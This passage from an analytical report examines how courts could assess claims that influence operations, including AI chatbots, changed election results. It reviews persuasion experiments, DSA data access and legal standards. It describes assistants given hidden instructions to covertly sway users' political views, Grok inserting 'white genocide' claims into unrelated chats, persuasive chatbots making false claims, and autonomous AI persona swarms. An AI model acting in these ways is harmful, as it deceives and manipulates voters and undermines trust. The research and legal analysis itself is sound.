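The calculation works best when the areas that receive the material are chosen at random. Allcott and colleagues compare several such experiments in their advertising study. The estimated effect was 0.92 votes per 1,000 views (standard error 0.66) across 189 postal districts in the 2016 Berlin state election, and −0.4 (standard error 8) across 853 Florida precincts in 2018. Even a properly randomised experiment can be too imprecise to distinguish a useless campaign from a very effective one.

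The people behind a covert operation don't assign exposure at random, so areas with high and low exposure can differ to begin with, just as exposed and unexposed people do. For example, places where many people watched Georgescu's videos probably had more young voters. Researchers can adjust for age and past election results, but they have to assume that no other relevant difference remains and that the material's influence stayed inside each area.

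### Comparing dates

A second method is to look for a jump in the polls when an operation starts. This assumes the polls are accurate, nothing else happened at the same time, and the operation came first. If a candidate becomes popular for other reasons, supporters will post more, so online activity and poll numbers will rise together.

The Romanian Intelligence Service reasoned this way when it credited TikTok with Georgescu's rise. The gap between the last poll it cited and his result comes to about 1.1 million votes, more than three times his lead over Ciolacu. The study of Russian holidays in 2016 had a better design, because the dates of those holidays do not depend on American politics.

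### Comparing exit polls with the count

A third method treats a gap between exit polls and official results as a sign of interference. In *Effect of influence in voter models*, Paul, Roy and Deb (2022) assume two candidates, with the eventual loser starting at a level of support p. An intervention then reaches a share π of all voters and switches any of the loser's supporters among them to the other candidate, which leaves p(1 − π). If p was 52 percent and π was 5 percent, the candidate ends up with 49.4 percent and loses. The method uses the exit poll to estimate p and tests whether the majority probably changed.

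The test flagged four states in the 2016 American presidential election: Michigan, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. Recounts and recount petitions there did not change any outcome, and Clinton won Nevada. Paul and colleagues say the recounts support their findings, but the fact that a recount took place shows only that someone requested it. A recount that confirms the result is evidence against the kind of interference the test is meant to detect.

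The problem is the assumption that the poll represents all voters. For Wisconsin, the researchers pooled polls from several dates with 192,636 respondents in total, which reduced the random error to about 0.2 percentage points. Clinton's share of the two-party vote was about 3 points higher in the pooled sample than in the official result. Such a gap would look like overwhelming proof in a test that allows only for random error, but Trump's supporters may have been less willing to answer. Adding respondents makes the problem worse because it shrinks the random error without reducing any such bias.

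Comparing an exit poll with the official count cannot detect an influence operation, even if the poll is perfect. If a fake account persuaded someone to choose Archer, that person marks Archer on the ballot and tells the pollster the same, so the persuasion creates no gap between the poll and the count. At most, a gap can help to reveal a false count.

### The missing records

Three pieces of information would replace most of the assumptions in the Romanian calculation. The first is how many adults in Romania, or Romanians abroad, saw the covert material before the polls closed on 24 November, and how often. The second is an estimate of what TikTok's recommendation system would have shown them without the fake accounts. TikTok holds the data for both. The third is how people who saw the material voted compared with similar people who did not. Nobody has that comparison, but researchers could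 have approximated it by surveying TikTok users who agreed to share their viewing histories, much as the 2016 study did with Twitter accounts.

Researchers who need a platform's records have often had to accept the platform's conditions. In the 2020 project, Meta supplied the data and its researchers took part. The academics took no money from Meta, controlled the analysis and the text, and had a guarantee that the company could not block publication. These are strong protections against a company hiding a result.

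These safeguards don't protect against a company changing what the researchers are measuring. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread, points out that Meta had special measures against misinformation in place around the 2020 election. If these made the ordinary feed less harmful than usual, the experiments may have underestimated the platform's effect at other times. The concern applies less to the experiment on leaving Facebook, which measured the effect of everything people would have seen there, but Facebook was unusually heavily policed during that experiment too.

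Gauthier and colleagues avoided the problem by working without X's cooperation, which was possible only because X let users choose between two feeds. Without that cooperation, they could record feeds at the end of the study only for the 599 participants who ran the recording tool. Stray and colleagues could change feeds in desktop browsers but not in the mobile apps.

### Access under the Digital Services Act

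Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to data from very large platforms, so they no longer depend on an invitation. One route covers public information, such as posts and their view counts. A second route, which covers internal data, opened on 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect.

To get internal data, researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. They must also need the data to study a systemic risk, a category that includes threats to elections. A national regulator (Ireland's, for TikTok and Meta) checks the application and sends the request to the platform. The platform can ask for changes to the request if it does not have the data, or if releasing the data would endanger security or trade secrets.

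The early results came mainly from enforcing researchers' access to public data. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made this access too burdensome. In December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing such access. Those decisions may make coordinated accounts easier to detect, but public data do not show which voters saw a post.

Vetted researchers could in principle ask TikTok for internal data on how many Romanian users saw videos that the fake accounts had boosted, broken down by date and region. If TikTok still has the records, that count would replace the assumed 3 million. Researchers would still not know the effect on votes, and surveying Romanians now about a choice they made in November 2024 would produce unreliable answers. The vetting is also too slow for a challenger who has a few days to file a complaint. For a future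 election, researchers would need to get their application approved and finish their first survey before the campaign begins.

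## What the standards demand of claims about AI persuasion

Archer's 400 fake accounts praised Archer in public posts. A chatbot can argue with each voter privately, answer objections and leave no public post. Researchers have measured the effect of such conversations on tens of thousands of people, so Bell could bring better evidence about persuasion than earlier challengers had. But in most of these experiments, researchers paid people to have the conversation, whereas a campaign first has to find willing voters.

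### Chatbots in three national elections

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with voters before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Participants named the issue that mattered most to them (some Americans named a personal quality instead), then exchanged messages with a chatbot instructed to promote one of the two leading candidates. Every group talked to a persuasive chatbot, so the experiments compared people whose chatbot favoured one candidate with people whose chatbot favoured the other. The outcome measured was how participants said they would vote if the election were held that day.

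| Election | Participants | Gain in intended votes for the chatbot's candidate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | Harris 3.1, Trump 2.2 |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | Carney 8.4, Poilievre 9.8 |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | Trzaskowski 9.5, Nawrocki 6.3 |

These figures probably overstate what one side's chatbot would achieve, because they measure the gap between two opposing chatbots. In the United States, support for Harris rose by only 2.1 points during the conversation, and support for Trump by 1.4.

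In a fourth experiment, about 500 people in Massachusetts discussed a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs with a chatbot. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), reports shifts in opinion of more than ten points on a 100-point scale. As with ordinary campaigning, opinions moved most where party labels gave voters little guidance.

Vargiu and Nai also report that about a third of the American effect remained a month later, but the evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. Lin and colleagues checked whether the people who had moved most during the conversation were still the furthest from their original answer. That pattern could appear even if the chatbot had persuaded nobody, because the first answer measured people's opinions imperfectly and both later answers reflect the same underlying opinion. A direct comparison of the two groups,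 which avoids this problem, found about a quarter of the original effect on candidate preference, and this was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The gain in intended votes for Harris persisted, at 3.0 points, but the gain for Trump was 0.04.

### Persuasiveness and accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) is the largest study. It tested 19 AI models on 707 political positions with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation with a model, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. The leading models of early 2025 moved opinions by about 9 to 12 points. Talking to GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and 36 to 42 percent of the conversation's effect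 remained after a month.

Chatbots were most persuasive when they made many factual claims. Instructing them to do so raised the average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, while tailoring the arguments to the participant added only 0.43 points. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, although it found no clear gain from interaction either.

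When the AI models made more claims, they also made more errors. Of the 466,769 claims that Hackenburg and colleagues checked, 81 percent were rated accurate. When they told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts in its arguments, its accuracy fell from 78 to 62 percent. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, with about 30 percent of its claims inaccurate.

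The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Lin and colleagues told their chatbots to stick to facts, but found that the chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. False claims that favour a candidate are therefore weak evidence that anyone told the chatbot to lie.

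### Newer models and real actions

AI companies have since replaced the models in both studies. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, though these are no longer the strongest available. The AI moved opinions by about 14 points. It beat elite debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and been paid to prepare for about eight hours. When the researchers limited the AI to human typing speed and message length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

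Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The date of a conversation therefore matters a great deal to a court, because the effect of one held on the eve of the election would have had little time to fade before the vote.

People's opinions are also a poor guide to their actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models asked people to sign real petitions. In the second of two experiments, the conversation raised signing by 19.7 percentage points. The instructions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. An election chatbot might therefore achieve more by getting Archer's supporters to vote than by converting Bell's. However, signing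 a petition during a paid survey takes much less effort than voting, so the 19.7-point figure can't be applied to turnout.

### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

In ordinary use, people rarely give a chatbot the chance to persuade them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose assistant and randomly assigned 3,160 Americans to different versions of it. One had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view on universal basic income (regular government payments to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other participants used an unmodified assistant, and at the end some of them also had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

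The hidden instruction moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations in eight weeks, and the single open conversation by 0.36. When the researchers counted support for a payment of $1,500 a month as if people were voting on it, the hidden instruction shifted support by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

The assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the people with the biased version never encountered the subject. This happened even though the researchers tried to encourage economic topics partway through by adding an economics story to the assistant's daily news digest and suggesting conversation topics on its home page. But the rarity of these mentions does not fully explain the result, because people whose earlier conversations had offered more openings heard more of the arguments and were no more persuaded. A passing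 remark in a conversation about something else is probably much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

Users given the biased version were slightly more likely to say that the assistant was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it. A less subtle instruction would be easier to spot. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatment.

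This study is the best evidence on covert persuasion by an assistant, but a determined company could do more. The researchers gave the model a restrained instruction and did not train it to persuade. On the other hand, they paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week and chose an issue on which opinions should be easy to change.

### The cost of reaching voters

A campaign with its own chatbot has to pay to attract users. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) found in surveys of 10,417 people that chatbots were about as persuasive as campaign videos. They then tried advertising a chatbot on Meta's platforms, with and without a $1 reward, and calculated what conversations would cost on Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money.

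| Method | Cost of contact | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement, no reward | $3.68 per conversation | $74 |
| Meta advertisement, $1 reward | $2.64 per conversation | $53 |
| Prolific | $2.39 per conversation | $48 |
| YouTube video advertisement | $0.05 per view | $100 |

The comparison favours the chatbots because Chen and colleagues assumed that a chatbot would be as effective in a real campaign as in their survey, but that a video would keep only 1 percent of its effect. This was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they asked, and the median was 14 percent. If both kept 14 percent, a persuaded voter would cost about $7 by video and $340 to $530 by chatbot. Also, the "persuaded voters" are people who changed their minds about college fees for undocumented immigrants, and winning a vote for a candidate may be harder.

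Getting enough voters to talk to the chatbot is a bigger obstacle than cost. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement with the $1 reward, only 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages. At that rate, if every voter in Archer and Bell's election had seen the advertisement, about 8,800 would have sent that many, and 57 percent of them would have had to switch their votes to change the winner. Even the most persuasive combination in the British experiments would move people who initially disagreed by only 26.5 points. A court could therefore dismiss a claim that a chatbot advertised this way decided the election, unless the records showed a far higher response.

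### How AI changes the chain of proof

The five claims that Bell has to prove remain the same, but AI makes some of them harder to establish and others easier.

**Conduct.** AI can vary its wording, which weakens detection methods that look for similar text, and a private chatbot may not post anything. Velez and colleagues point out that a hidden instruction must still affect a chatbot's replies, so outside auditors could regularly ask it the same questions and look for a change. This works only if someone recorded its answers before the change. A chatbot that remembers its users may also respond differently to an auditor's new account than to a voter's.

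To prove that anyone broke the law, Bell would need evidence that someone arranged the bias, such as an instruction to slant the model's answers or a payment for doing so. A slanted answer is not enough, because training can give a model a bias that nobody intended.

**Attribution.** A commercial AI company may have an operator's account details, payments and prompts, which could be a much better record than investigators usually get. But Hackenburg and colleagues trained a small, freely available model to be about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone who runs such a model on their own computer leaves no logs with an AI company.

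A chatbot company's logs can show exposure, meaning which accounts received which replies and whether the user kept talking. This is better evidence than a view count, but only the company has it, and the conversations are private. Companies can publish totals instead. According to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues, about 0.51 percent of American conversations with its chatbot Claude in the last week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting. Users asked for a voting recommendation in about 0.01 percent, or roughly 25 of the 250,000 conversations in the sample. Such totals help a court judge whether a claim is plausible, though outsiders cannot check how the company classified the conversations.

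**Effect.** An average effect of 2 percentage points might mean that the chatbot won over 2 percent of every group, or 20 percent of a tenth of voters and nobody else. If an operator can find that tenth and talk only to them, the average from a general sample will badly underestimate the votes gained per conversation. The small benefit of tailored arguments in the experiments does not rule out a larger gain from choosing whom to target, because the researchers tailored the message but did not select the most persuadable people.

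### Swarms of AI personas

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) warns of a more ambitious kind of operation, in which many AI agents imitate a human community. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) offers a definition that investigators could apply. In a swarm, several AI agents keep partly stable identities or roles, share information, adapt to the reactions they get and pursue a common goal with some independence. Accounts that people still largely direct are coordinated personas, however good the AI's writing is. The components of swarms already exist, but nobody has yet proved that fully autonomous swarms are in wide use.

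A swarm of AI agents would make inauthenticity easier to prove than it was with Romania's TikTok volunteers, because no genuine supporter runs any of the accounts. But intent could be harder to prove. If the agents choose their own tactics, an operator can say that nobody told them to lie or break spending rules.

AI companies' reports on operations they have disrupted are useful because they draw on the operators' own requests. In a case like the commercial operation that Anthropic reported in 2025, the AI company can document what its model wrote, but the posts usually appear on other companies' platforms, and those companies hold the records of who saw them. The reports also leave out operations that the AI company missed or that used another company's model.

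### A hidden instruction and three legal rules

Suppose 500,000 of the million voters use the same AI assistant. After Archer wins by 10,000 votes, an employee reveals that for eight weeks the assistant had a hidden instruction to favour Archer whenever it could do so unnoticed. Without the instruction, half of its users would have voted for Bell.

The experiment on basic income measured the effect of arguing against people's existing views, so its estimate applies only to the 250,000 users who preferred Bell. A shift of 1 percentage point among them would switch 2,500 votes, half of what Bell needs. The 95 percent interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, or from a loss of 4,000 votes for Archer to a gain of 9,250. The chance that at least 5,001 people switched, calculated by the method in the previous section, is about one in four.

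That estimate is probably too high, because Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects in a prominent election than on a little-discussed policy. If the expert instead used the average effect of campaign contact in American general elections, the chance would be below 1 in 10,000.

Under a possible-effect standard, Bell could win in a country such as Germany, where a one-in-four chance is probably "concrete and not entirely remote". Bell would first have to prove that the instruction existed and broke a law, for example because the company's help was an undeclared campaign contribution. The court would also need the dates of the instruction, logs showing that enough voters received slanted replies to make a different result possible, and a study whose range of effects includes 2 points.

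Under the more-likely-than-not standard, Bell would lose in Norway on these figures. To win, Bell would need an experiment that randomly gave comparable voters this assistant with or without the instruction and found an effect that was probably above 2 points. An experiment like the one on basic income would need about 9,300 participants, instead of 2,566, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a two-point effect. It would also take weeks, and people who already knew who had won might respond differently. The evidence would be better if the company had first introduced the instruction for a random half of its users, because researchers could then survey both halves about how they had voted.

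Under Brazil's gravity standard, Bell would not need to estimate votes. The text of the instruction, its duration and the number of users would provide the evidence of content and reach that was missing from the WhatsApp case. A court would still have to accept that an AI assistant counts as media, or that the company's help was an abuse of economic power. Evidence that Archer's campaign had asked for the instruction would strengthen the case and could make Archer ineligible for future elections. If the logs showed only that the assistant had favoured Archer, with no evidence of an instruction or a payment, Bell would have the same difficulty as Lula's campaign had with Meta, and would need evidence of intent.

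### Strict rules and loose ones

A strict outcome test could leave Bell without a remedy even if the hidden instruction had switched 6,000 votes. Those voters would be 2.4 percent of the users who preferred Bell, and no study available within the deadline could reliably distinguish 2.4 percent from 1 percent. The accused company would also hold the best evidence. Anyone planning such an operation could expect these difficulties to keep the result from being overturned, and could reduce that risk further by using a private model and keeping no logs.

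A loose test would create the opposite problem by giving every narrow loser a case. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week. In almost any close election in a country where chatbots are popular, the number of voters who have used one will exceed the winner's margin. Among so many conversations, the losing side will be able to find false or slanted answers that favoured the winner, or produce them with leading questions. If such answers were enough to show that AI "may have affected" the result, a court could discard a million valid votes because of a software error.

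Requiring AI companies to preserve election-related logs and past versions of their models' instructions would help both honest challengers and falsely accused winners, without making annulment easier. If a company destroyed the records, a court could fine it, as Brazil's electoral court fined Meta for supplying incomplete data. Treating the missing logs as proof that votes had changed would be much harder to justify, because it would punish Archer and Archer's voters for something the company did.
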